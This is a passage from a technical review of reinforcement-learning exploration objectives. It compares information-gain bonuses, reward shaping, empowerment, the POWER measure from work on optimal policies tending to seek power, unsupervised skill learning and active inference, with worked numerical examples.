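Here $h_0$ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had only its initial beliefs. It is high one step from a known goal and low at the edge of an icy cliff. The value of information is what the agent's experience adds to that. Searching an empty part of a maze adds value because it leaves less to search, whereas watching television may teach the agent a lot but add no value because the agent can't use what it learns.

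The value of information also depends on what the agent could still find out. After one LOOK, the reading is worth 0.4 if the agent must answer immediately. If it could take more LOOKs, each reducing its reward by 0.01, the reading would be worth only 0.01, because another LOOK could replace it.

This split explains what different bonuses do for a learning algorithm that cannot plan so far ahead. Bonuses for information gain, prediction error or rarely visited states direct it towards valuable information, while a bonus for being near the goal directs it towards valuable positions. A bonus misleads the algorithm when what it measures doesn't match the value. For example, a noisy screen produces prediction error but no useful information.

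### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn a task. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that some extra rewards never change which policy is best. They start from a potential $\phi$, a number for how desirable each state is, and pay the agent the discounted new potential minus the old one. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history, and so on what the agent has learned:

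$$F_{t+1}=\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)\big]=\gamma^T\phi(h_T)-\phi(h_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the entropies did in the telescoping sum for information gain. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\phi(h_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\phi(h_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so the bonus cannot change their ranking. Lidayan and colleagues prove that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one problem.

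The usual information bonus lacks the discount. With $\phi=-H(b)$, the neutral bonus is

$$H(b_t)-\gamma H(b_{t+1})=\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]+(1-\gamma)H(b_{t+1})$$

The first bracket is the drop in entropy. The second term gives the agent a small reward for its remaining uncertainty, which removes the incentive to learn sooner than the task requires.

Lidayan and colleagues note that the plain drop in entropy has the right form when $\gamma=1$. In a task that ends, however, the telescoping sum still includes the final potential, which depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose each LOOK reduces reward by 0.01, the agent may take at most two, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 per bit. The second LOOK then earns an average bonus of 0.021, so the agent takes it although it does not improve the answer. To make the bonus neutral, the designer must also reward the uncertainty that remains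 when the agent answers. The total is then $0.531+0.469=1$ bit after one LOOK and $0.742+0.258=1$ bit after two.

An agent that learns over many episodes keeps what it has learned, so it would be wrong to reset the potential at the end of each one. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus eventually does almost no harm to the final policy if its potential is bounded and never falls. They include information gain among the bonuses that naturally fit this condition, but a potential equal to minus the entropy can fall, as it does when a second LOOK contradicts the first. The number of different things the agent has tried meets the condition.

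They tested such a count with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A standard learning algorithm tried more levers with the bonus than without it and still settled on the rewarded one. A bonus for varied lever pulls, which does not have the neutral form, made the agent keep switching between the rewarded lever and the others. In another test, a car had to build up speed in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. Rewarding the car's distance from the bottom of the valley led it to avoid the flag, because reaching the flag would end the episode and the bonuses. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped the car reach the flag sooner.

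A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can speed up learning, but an agent that maximises the combined reward perfectly behaves as it would without the bonus. If an information bonus changes the best policy, the agent gives information some weight beyond its usefulness for earning the original reward.

### Paying early for useful knowledge

Despite its title, *Knowledge Is Reward* values knowledge only for the external reward it makes possible. Its method pays the agent for that reward as soon as it learns something useful. The potential is the value of current information, $v^c$: what the agent would earn on average if it drew one environment from its belief and acted for good as if that were the real one. The immediate payment for a step is

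$$\lambda_t=r_t+\gamma v^c_{t+1}-v^c_t$$

With the hidden bit, the agent would draw a value at random from its belief and name it, which gives the right answer with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is 0.5 at the start and 0.82 after one LOOK. With no discounting, the first LOOK gives an immediate reward of 0.32, and answering then gives the remaining $0.9-0.82=0.08$. A second LOOK would give 0.07 and leave 0.01 for answering, so the agent would get the same 0.08 in total as it gets by answering after the first.

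Ambrogioni tested the method in a T-shaped maze. One arm gave a reward of 1 at every step and the other gave −7, and a cue at the foot of the maze showed which arm was which. Choosing an arm blindly gives an average reward of −3 per step, so an agent that hasn't seen the cue does best to avoid both. An ordinary algorithm with access to the same beliefs typically learned to walk towards the arms and stop, which gave it no reward. With the method's early rewards, the agent learned in most runs to visit the cue first and then go to the right arm.

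In a larger task, a "treasure map" in the middle of a grid gave information about the rewards everywhere else. On a seven-by-seven grid, the agent given early rewards earned 15.3 on average, against 10.4 for both an ordinary learner and Thompson sampling, and it was the only one that learned to visit the map. The ordinary learner used a different type of neural network, which may account for part of its shortfall. But the true reward was the same for all three, so the other two had the same reason to visit the map and failed to learn to do so.

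### How much a curious agent can lose

Designers often add a plain information bonus and rely on it to fade. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it does fade if the agent's beliefs converge on the truth as data accumulate. The information gain from another observation then goes to zero, and the value of each policy converges to its value under the external reward alone. A bonus for prediction error is not guaranteed to fade in a noisy environment.

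The fading can be slow. For one class of smooth environments, they derive a rate of

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the states and actions together, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the environment's dynamics are. With $\alpha=1$, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten. Choosing observations well may speed this up.

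For a fixed unknown with finitely many possibilities, the total loss also has a simple limit. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for external reward, and let $\pi_w$ be the best policy when each bit earns an extra $w$. Since $\pi_w$ scores at least as well on the combined objective,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_w)\le w\,\big[I(\pi_w)-I(\pi^*)\big]\le w\,H(b_0)$$

where $I(\pi)$ is the total information that policy $\pi$ is expected to gain. The agent cannot learn more than it did not know at the start. With one hidden bit and a bonus of 0.1 per bit, it gives up at most 0.1 of expected reward, however expensive the LOOKs are. A reward for surprise has no such limit, because STATIC would pay one bit at every step.

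A large weight can still do damage before the bonus fades. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated agent to get through a wall with four doors, each open half the time. It could sense the doors, more accurately from close by, or crash into one, which carried a larger penalty but showed for certain whether that door was open. Trained on the external reward alone, the agent moved quickly to the wall, sensed once or twice and went through the nearest open door, almost always without a crash.

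The researchers then added a bonus for changes in belief. They summed the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possibilities and multiplied the total by a weight of 0, 10 or 100. A crash that settled a 50/50 question about one door changed the probabilities by a total of 1, so it earned a bonus of 100 at the highest weight. At that weight, they saw the agent crash into doors more often, because the bonus outweighed the penalty. They describe this only qualitatively and give no crash rate.

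Their agent started with advice from experts that each assumed a particular arrangement of doors, and it learned when to override them. Two other learning algorithms, which had no such advice, could not learn the door task or two mazes with hidden goals without the bonus. With it, they succeeded only partly. As in Ambrogioni's maze, the external reward justified gathering information, but an algorithm could still fail to discover this.

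### Exploring only to learn

In the preprint *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, which has not been peer reviewed, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) argue that exploration should not serve reward at all. They reason that finding the best way to explore for reward is intractable, whereas learning has many uses, from understanding causes to recovering from injury. They also note that some animals will give something up to get information. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) likewise describe how humans and other animals reliably prefer to have information even when they cannot use it.

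Peterson and Verstynen define the value $E_t$ of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory, whether or not what it learns is true or useful. This value is never negative, and with repeated observation it falls below a threshold that they call boredom. The agent's objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\max[E_t,R_t]$$

where $R_t$ is the external reward. Their rule compares the total reward the agent could collect from now on with the total information it could collect. It follows the best policy for reward if the first is at least as large, and the best policy for information otherwise. They accept that information value is a reward if "reward" means anything that motivates behaviour. The disagreement is over whether its worth derives from external reward.

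The preprint presents the rule as optimal, but the rule can fail even by the preprint's own objective. Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. The first gives a reward of 3 and then nothing. The second gives a reward of 2 and then 2 bits of information. The most reward the agent can collect is 3 and the most information is 2, so an agent following the rule takes the first corridor and scores 3. The second would have scored $2+2=4$. The preprint's proof covers only the collection of information, and it assumes that the agent can perfectly undo the effect of its last observation on its memory. The combined rule comes from replacing the payoffs for single steps with totals for the whole future, and the corridor example shows that this substitution is invalid.

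The objective also compares reward with information, which have no common unit. Suppose the agent has one step left and can either work for a reward of 0.4 or LOOK at a hidden bit that does not affect reward. LOOK gives 0.531 bits of information, so the agent should look. Measured in nats, the same information is 0.368, so the agent should work. Peterson and Verstynen assume that reward and information are equally important for survival, but that assumption does not determine how much reward one bit is worth.

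A 2019 version of the preprint, *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, claimed a solution with no regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 on 90 percent of pulls and another on 10 percent. An agent that doesn't know which is which earns 0.5 on average from its first pull, instead of 0.9. Every agent, however curious, has this regret of 0.4 unless learning counts as reward. The 2022 version concedes that it replaces an unsolvable problem with a related, solvable one, and that in this sense it "might have cheated".

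Their simulations support a more modest claim. They compared eight ways of exploring on sets of levers with different payoffs, tuning each one separately for each task. The curious agent collected as much reward as the others or more, though most of its advantages were small. It did much better when the best lever looked poor for the first 20 trials, where the others performed little better than chance. It was also less sensitive to its settings. None of the other methods planned over future beliefs, so the simulations compared the curious agent only with other shortcuts, not with the best possible exploration for reward.

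In most of these simulations, the agent's memory recorded how often each action had produced each reward, and its information value was the change in those estimates. The agent was therefore curious about which levers gave rewards, which a reward maximiser would also need to find out.

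## Is empowerment a stand-in for reward when goals are unknown?

An agent that knows its reward can work out which information will help it, but the reward isn't always known in advance. An animal doesn't know what it will need next season, and an engineer may train a robot before choosing its tasks. Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can still bring about, so it might stand in for the unknown reward. We can easily write empowerment as a reward, but showing that more empowerment leads to more reward later is harder, because this depends on how the possible rewards are spread over the outcomes.

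### A fixed number for each state

An agent that knows how its environment works can compute the empowerment of every state in advance. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) point out that adding these fixed values to an external reward still gives an ordinary Markov decision process. Maximising the sum of empowerment over time is therefore ordinary reward maximisation.

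For example, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent can stay forever in a place with 1 bit of empowerment, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$ bits. If it instead spends three steps in places with no empowerment and then stays forever in a place with 2 bits, the total is $0.9^3\times20\approx14.6$ bits, so it should move.

This is an exact reduction by representation, and it is more useful than the reward of +1 and −1 that fits any known policy, because the designer doesn't have to know in advance where the agent should go. But the designer must calculate a channel capacity for every state, and the resulting values apply only to one body in one environment. Cutting the lamp's wire changes them, and so does changing the agent's sensors, since empowerment counts only effects the agent can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, call empowerment "universal"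 because the same rule produces the values in every environment.

### When the agent is still learning

Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the lamp's wire is cut. Turning the switch off always leaves the lamp dark, and turning it on lights the lamp with probability 1/2. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, $\log_2 1.25\approx0.322$ bits. Turning the switch on once reveals whether the wire is cut. Empowerment then rises to 1 bit or falls to 0, so it averages 0.5 bits. Klyubin and colleagues show that knowing more about the situation never reduces empowerment on average.

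An agent that calculates empowerment from its current belief therefore has a reason to test the switch. Its reward now depends on its beliefs, as information gain does. But an agent could also calculate the empowerment of each possible world separately and average the results. Its empowerment would then average 0.5 bits both before and after the test, so it would have no reason to test anything.

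In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) recount a disagreement about whether empowerment motivates an agent to improve its model of the environment. Schmidhuber suggested in 2010 that it does not. Christoph Salge and colleagues later speculated that it might, because an agent needs an accurate model to control what it senses. The lamp example shows that either can be right, depending on how the agent handles its uncertainty. Even an agent that tests the switch would learn only what affects its control. If the lamp's state is the only outcome that counts, a LOOK at the hidden bit adds 0.531 bits of information but no empowerment.

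### What the agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry, and a given policy may carry less. Belikov calls the amount that the current policy creates "on-policy empowerment". An agent that always turns the lamp on has 1 bit of empowerment but no on-policy empowerment, because it never varies its action. The corresponding reward for a single step is

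$$\log_2\frac{p(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $p(a\mid s,s')$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$, judging from the states before and after. An agent that sets the lamp by tossing a fair coin receives $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ at every step. In practice, a program learns to guess the action from the two states, and errors in its guesses can only lower the average reward.

No fixed reward on states and actions has the same optimal policies as this objective. With the lamp, on-policy empowerment is highest only if the agent tosses a fair coin at every step, and any fixed reward that makes this optimal also makes it optimal to leave the lamp on. But the problem is less serious than for state-visitation entropy. The information the agent creates in a state depends only on the odds it uses in that state, so we can recover a fixed reward by treating the choice of odds as the action.

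Leibfried and colleagues use this structure to weigh reward against on-policy empowerment. Their equation for the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha R(s,a)+\beta\log\frac{p(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma V(s')\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights. They prove that the equation has a unique solution and that repeated updates converge to it.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it turns the lamp on, both weights are 1, and information is measured in nats. The best policy turns the lamp on 73 percent of the time and scores 1.31 per step, compared with 1 for always turning it on and 1.19 for deciding by a fair coin toss. If the bonus were each state's empowerment instead, the agent would always turn the lamp on, because its empowerment is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

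Leibfried and colleagues tested both kinds of bonus on simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. Both improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, rewarding on-policy empowerment helped a four-legged robot early in training, and adding a learned estimate of empowerment to a strong standard algorithm helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither method was consistently better than the standard algorithm alone. The researchers attribute this to possible conflicts between maximising reward and maximising empowerment, since a task may give high rewards in states with low empowerment.

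### A utility for agents without a goal

The external reward was known in those experiments, but Klyubin and colleagues had proposed empowerment for organisms that lack a specific drive for their situation. Evolutionary feedback is sparse, and one wrong action can kill, so such an organism needs a quick way to judge its present state.

Klyubin and colleagues noticed that many things organisms want give them more options. A high concentration of sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In some board games, such as Othello, the number of moves available to a player is a good guide to the strength of the position. Empowerment generalises this count to noisy environments and limited sensors. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that it could guide behaviour until evolution develops more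 specialised drives. Others have since used it to explain how children explore and to describe an ideal universal AI.

This is an argument for an instrumental reduction, because the options matter for what the agent may later gain from them. But counting options ignores their value, so a choice among four inedible plants scores higher than a choice between food and water.

### The average best return

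Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the value of options directly. They define the POWER of a state as the average, over a distribution of possible rewards $R$, of the best return that the agent could get from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the return of the best policy for reward $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

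Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors before it learns the reward for any outcome. The left door leads to four outcomes and the right door to two others. Once it is through, the agent learns the rewards, chooses an outcome and stays there. POWER is then the expected value of the highest reward behind the door. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected highest of $n$ rewards is $n/(n+1)$.

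| Door | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, all payoffs independent | POWER, the left door's four outcomes always pay alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (four outcomes) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Right (two outcomes) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When rewards are independent, the left door has both more empowerment and more POWER. But if the four outcomes on the left always give the same reward, the agent gains nothing by choosing among them, and the right door has more POWER. If those four rewards are identical only some of the time and otherwise independent, the right door has more POWER once the chance that they are identical exceeds 44 percent.

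### What the stand-in needs

In this simple choice, empowerment ranks the doors correctly if the payoffs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping payoffs between outcomes doesn't change how likely any pattern is. Any two outcomes on the left then have the same expected best payoff as the two on the right, and the other two on the left can only raise it. The payoffs are not exchangeable when the left door's four outcomes always have the same payoff, because the agent knows which outcomes share a payoff. They are also not exchangeable if one door's outcomes usually have lower payoffs.

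Exchangeability does not guarantee that empowerment and POWER favour the same choice when chance affects where the agent ends up. Suppose a third door leads to 32 outcomes half the time and to a single outcome otherwise. Its average empowerment is 2.5 bits, more than the 2 bits behind the left door. But with independent uniform payoffs, its average POWER is only $0.5\times0.970+0.5\times0.5\approx0.735$, less than the left door's 0.8. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit of empowerment but a shrinking amount of expected reward. Empowerment and POWER would have the same optimal policies in general only if they ranked gambles between states, as well as the states themselves, in the same order.

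Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states, and prove a result that holds for any distribution of rewards. If one state's options include a copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more POWER as give the second more. For example, suppose four of the six outcomes always have the same reward as each other. There are 15 ways to choose those four. The left door has more POWER in six of them, the right door has more in one, and the two are equal in eight.

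A related theorem implies that in Pac-Man, for example, most rearrangements of a reward make it optimal for a player who cares about the long-run average to avoid dying immediately. A player who dies is stuck with one final picture, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. This result supports the instrumental reduction, because agents with many different rewards would all keep their options open. But that inference assumes that every rearrangement counts equally, and Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than assign rewards at random. Their theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments.

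### Options along the way

Empowerment and POWER can differ even when payoffs are independent and the environment is deterministic, because the usual definition of empowerment counts only the outcomes at the end of a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues compare environments that differ in how much control the agent has before the final step.

For example, suppose an agent first chooses between A and B and then reaches C or D. In one environment, A always leads to C and B to D. In the other, the agent can reach C or D from either A or B. Both environments give 1 bit of empowerment over one step and 1 bit over two. If all four places have independent payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent collects the payoffs of the two it visits, its expected best total is 1.233 in the first environment and 1.333 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could reflect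 this difference if it measured control over the whole path.

An action can also have higher POWER without being optimal for most rewards. In another of their examples, one action keeps three final states within reach and the other keeps only two. The first action has higher POWER (0.75 against 0.667), but for two thirds of the rewards it is only a detour and the second action is optimal.

Both measures can also credit an agent with options it doesn't know how to use. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an enormous number of actions. Two each lead to a different rare outcome, and all the others lead to the same common one, so an agent that tries actions at random is very unlikely to find the rare outcomes. They compare this with a person choosing lottery numbers. Some choice would win, but it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They propose replacing the best policy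 for each reward with the policy the agent would actually use. The agent's power then grows as it learns what its actions do, and the state that gives it the most power may change.

### Learning skills without a reward

A program can also measure options by what an agent has learned to do. Mutual-information skill learning, of which DIAYN is an example, trains one policy to behave in different ways depending on a label $z$. At the start of each run, the program draws a label at random. A classifier then tries to identify the label from the states that the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

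$$\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With two equally likely labels, the agent receives 0.848 bits if the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9 and nothing if the classifier can't tell them apart. The average reward never exceeds the mutual information between labels and states, so raising it pushes the skills towards different parts of the environment.

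Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, ask how well such skills prepare an agent for an unknown reward. They assume that the skills maximise the mutual information exactly. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of each skill's state distribution from the average over all skills. Maximising it therefore spreads the skills as far apart as possible, to corners of the polytope of possible state distributions. Each corner is optimal for some reward on states, so every skill is too.

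However, the skills do not cover all rewards. The number of different skills cannot exceed the number of states, except in special cases where many corners are equally far from the average. With ten states and four actions, there could be as many as $4^{10}$ corners, or about a million, but the agent would learn at most ten skills. In one example with three states, it learns only two. An agent that receives a new reward and picks its best existing skill will therefore often do worse than it could.

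The second result is more favourable. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a distribution over states and adapts to a new reward. Its total loss is the reward it still misses after adapting plus the KL divergence of its new distribution from the starting one. They prove that starting from the skills' average state distribution minimises this loss for the worst possible reward.

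For example, if an agent can choose freely among three places, the best start is to spend a third of its time in each. Moving entirely to any one of them then adds $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits to the loss. If it started with 80 percent of its time in one place and 10 percent in each of the others, moving entirely to one of the less visited places would add 3.32 bits.

This guarantee concerns the worst-case reward, whereas POWER is an average over rewards. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can change its state distribution directly and exactly. Real learning algorithms adjust a policy's parameters and must explore to learn how those adjustments change the states the agent visits. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore describe their model of adaptation as idealised.

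### Empowerment against curiosity

Massari and colleagues compared a reward inspired by empowerment with one inspired by information gain in three small grid worlds. The agent saw only the nearby squares and received an external reward of 1 only when it reached a goal.

The empowerment-inspired agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as input. Its bonus was the improvement in prediction from including the action. The "curious" agent received a bonus when a network compressed the current observation poorly. The table shows how many steps, in millions, each agent needed to succeed, averaged over ten runs. A run that never succeeded counted as ten million steps.

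| Task | No bonus | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through three rooms to a goal | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Get a key from one room and a ball from another | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In the first task, both bonuses helped and curiosity helped more. In the second, the differences were significant only when the researchers left out one unusual run, and the curious agent was then faster than the other two. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was significantly faster than the other two.

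These results show that rewarding control can help an agent find a distant reward, but they do not settle whether empowerment explores as well as information gain. The curious agent's bonus measured novelty, so random noise could have attracted it. The bonus for control approximated the information that the current policy created, and that approximation depended on several assumptions. The researchers also tuned the networks by hand for each task, and they describe their results as preliminary.

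### Empowered agents in larger worlds

Until recently, agents that maximised empowerment worked mainly in small environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) used skill learning to estimate empowerment in larger ones. Its main test was Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the player collects materials, makes tools and fights enemies.

The method trains two policies. In each run, the first moves the agent to a new state, and the second carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A classifier predicts the skill from the state where it began and a later state, and its score is the second policy's reward. The average value of eight random skills from a state estimates that state's empowerment, and this estimate is the first policy's reward. The first policy therefore learns to reach states from which the agent can do many different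 things. Its reward changes during training as the skills and the classifier improve, although the empowerment being estimated is fixed for each state.

In Craftax-Classic, the agents completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run without being rewarded for them. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier method without external rewards completed about 5.5. Their agents collected wood, built crafting tables, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. Early in training, some also built a shelter. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

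The comparison with earlier work needs some caution. The paper gives the length of training as one billion steps in its text but two billion in its table of settings. The method also copied game states to try out extra skills from them, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every counted one. The highest score, more than nine achievements, came from a version whose reward left out a correction term and so no longer estimated empowerment. Including that term throughout training led to far fewer achievements, whereas the main version phased it in gradually.

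The team also tested a robot arm with blocks and a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. The arm moved close to the blocks and stayed there, and its skills then knocked them in different directions. Two earlier methods for maximising empowerment mostly failed to find such positions, although the team had to reconstruct parts of both because complete code was unavailable.

These experiments are only indirect evidence that empowerment can stand in for an unknown reward. A direct test would place agents in states with high or low empowerment, give them new rewards and compare how much they collect. Ji and colleagues instead counted achievements and measured how close their robots came to useful positions. Counting achievements is closer to a direct test, because the agent knew nothing about the 22 goals, but the game's designers chose those goals to reward gathering and using materials.

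The researchers also had to decide which outcomes count. In the game, they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. If health and hunger had also counted, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill. For the four-legged robot, they tried two choices in the same arena. The robot went to the centre, where it had the most room to move, when every joint angle and position counted, and to the ball when only the ball's position counted. Each choice is an assumption about which differences between outcomes might affect a later reward.

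## Do the theories that unify the two show that they are one objective?

Putting reward and information into a single formula, as several theories do, doesn't make them the same objective. Adding reward to information, for example, doesn't make the two equal. A theory may also become reward maximisation at one extreme setting but differ from it at every other. To be identical in the sense of a reduction by representation, the two objectives would need to have exactly the same optimal policies.

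### Writing a reward as a probability

Most of these theories begin by turning a reward into a probability distribution. For a finite number of outcomes $s$ with rewards $R(s)$, the target distribution

$$C(s)=\frac{2^{\lambda R(s)}}{\sum_{s'}2^{\lambda R(s')}}$$

gives a higher probability to outcomes with a higher reward. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how many bits a unit of reward is worth. Taking the logarithm of $C(s)$ gives back the reward, multiplied by $\lambda$ and shifted by a constant. Neither change affects which policy is best, so an agent that maximises expected reward also maximises the expected log-probability of its outcomes under the target. This translation works for any reward on finitely many outcomes, so it tells us nothing about a particular agent.

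If $Q$ is the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces, the expected log-probability splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log_2 C(s)]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,C)$$

Maximising reward is therefore the same as minimising the sum of the outcomes' entropy and their divergence from the target. This objective penalises entropy, whereas an agent that seeks variety would try to increase it.

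Suppose the agent in the two freely connected rooms receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and $\lambda=1$. The target probabilities are then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

| Policy | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from target (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| A two thirds of the time | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| A half of the time | 1 | 0.085 | 1.085 |
| Always B | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

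Always choosing A gives the lowest sum, although another policy matches the target exactly.

A reward maximiser still has no separate preference for predictability. If both rooms gave the same reward, the target would be an even split and the divergence would be $1-H(Q)$. The sum would then be one bit for every policy, so the agent would be indifferent between policies. The entropy inside the divergence always cancels the entropy outside it, because expected reward is linear in $Q$. The identity, though correct, therefore only rearranges the reward objective.

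Describing the outcomes differently can even make the entropy term irrelevant. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step, and the agent either ignores it and stays in A or uses it to choose the room. If the outcome includes the result of the toss, and the target gives heads and tails equal probability in each room, both policies produce one bit of entropy. Their divergences are 0.585 and 1.085 bits, the same as their sums in the table. Maximising reward is now equivalent to minimising divergence from the target, but only because the outcome includes the toss, and the agent still does not match the target for the rooms alone.

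### Matching the target for its own sake

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) separates the two goals in the table. An "evidence objective" maximises the expected log-probability under the target, which amounts to maximising reward. A "divergence objective" minimises only the divergence. In a numerical example where the target had peaks at 1 and 4, optimising the evidence objective produced one very sharp spike at the target's highest point, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two objectives coincide only when the target is sharply peaked.

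In the two rooms, the agent does best on the divergence objective by spending two thirds of its time in A. Like state-visitation entropy, this objective violates the independence axiom because a random choice between two policies can score better than either. So no fixed reward can express it, even one that depends on the whole history.

Millidge and colleagues argue that information seeking comes from the divergence objective. A low divergence requires varied observations, and the entropy of an observation $O$ has two parts:

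$$H(O)=I(X;O)+H(O\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the hidden state of the world. The first part is information gain, which the agent has a reason to increase, but the second part is noise, which counts just as much. If the target gives readings of 0 and 1 equal probability, LOOK and STATIC both match it perfectly, so each has zero divergence. LOOK provides 0.531 bits of information gain, but the formula's other term cancels this exactly, so the agent has no reason to prefer LOOK.

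The paper also claims that evidence objectives effectively require an agent to minimise information gain, since they minimise the entropy of observations. The cancellation in the two-room example shows why this claim is too strong. An agent whose reward does not depend on the readings is indifferent to their entropy, and an agent that must name the hidden bit will give up to 0.4 of reward for a LOOK. The derivation compares fixed sequences of actions, so it leaves out the benefit of choosing later actions based on earlier observations.

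The distinction may still help to explain some behaviour. If one lever pays out 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the second about 10 percent of the time, although always choosing the first would earn more. Millidge and colleagues present this "probability matching" as a natural result of minimising a divergence, but it follows only under particular conditions. If the target covers both the lever and the payoff, and the agent can randomise, its odds of choosing the better lever are $2^{0.8\lambda}$ to one. These odds equal nine to one only when $\lambda$ is about 3.96, and nothing in the theory explains why people should have that value.

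### What expected free energy adds

Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience, combines target matching with a further term. It holds that the brain carries out approximate Bayesian inference and that an agent acts to bring about the states it characteristically occupies or prefers. The agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference*, write it as

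$$G=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,C(s)]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\,H[P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about an observation $o$ if the agent knew the state $s$. The ambiguity term separates LOOK from STATIC, since it is 0.469 bits for LOOK and one bit for STATIC.

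If the preferences concern observations instead of states, and the agent's inference is exact, the same kind of calculation gives

$$G=-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 C(o)]-I(s;o)$$

The first term is an ordinary expected reward and the second is information gain, both with their signs reversed. Minimising $G$ therefore maximises the sum of expected reward and information gain.

An agent may choose different actions under these two forms. Suppose it can also watch a BLANK wall, which always looks the same. The table shows the expected free energy of each action for an agent with no preference among states and for one with no preference among the three possible readings (0, 1 and blank). The middle column leaves out a constant that is the same for all three actions.

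| Action | Information gain (bits) | $G$, all states equally preferred | $G$, all readings equally preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1.054 |
| STATIC | 0 | 1 | 1.585 |
| BLANK | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |

The agent chooses LOOK if it has equal preferences over readings, but watches the wall, whose appearance is unambiguous and uninformative, if it has equal preferences over states. Da Costa and colleagues give a rule for matching preferences over states with preferences over observations, and the two forms agree if the preferences follow it. The two sets of equal preferences do not follow it here. Whether minimising expected free energy makes an agent curious therefore depends partly on whether its designer specifies preferences over states or over observations.

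Even when expected free energy favours information, it does so by adding information gain to a reward. The two terms can be compared in bits because the designer has set $\lambda$, which fixes how many bits a unit of reward is worth. If the agent can either LOOK or work for a reward of 0.4, it looks when $\lambda$ is below 1.33 and works when $\lambda$ is above it.

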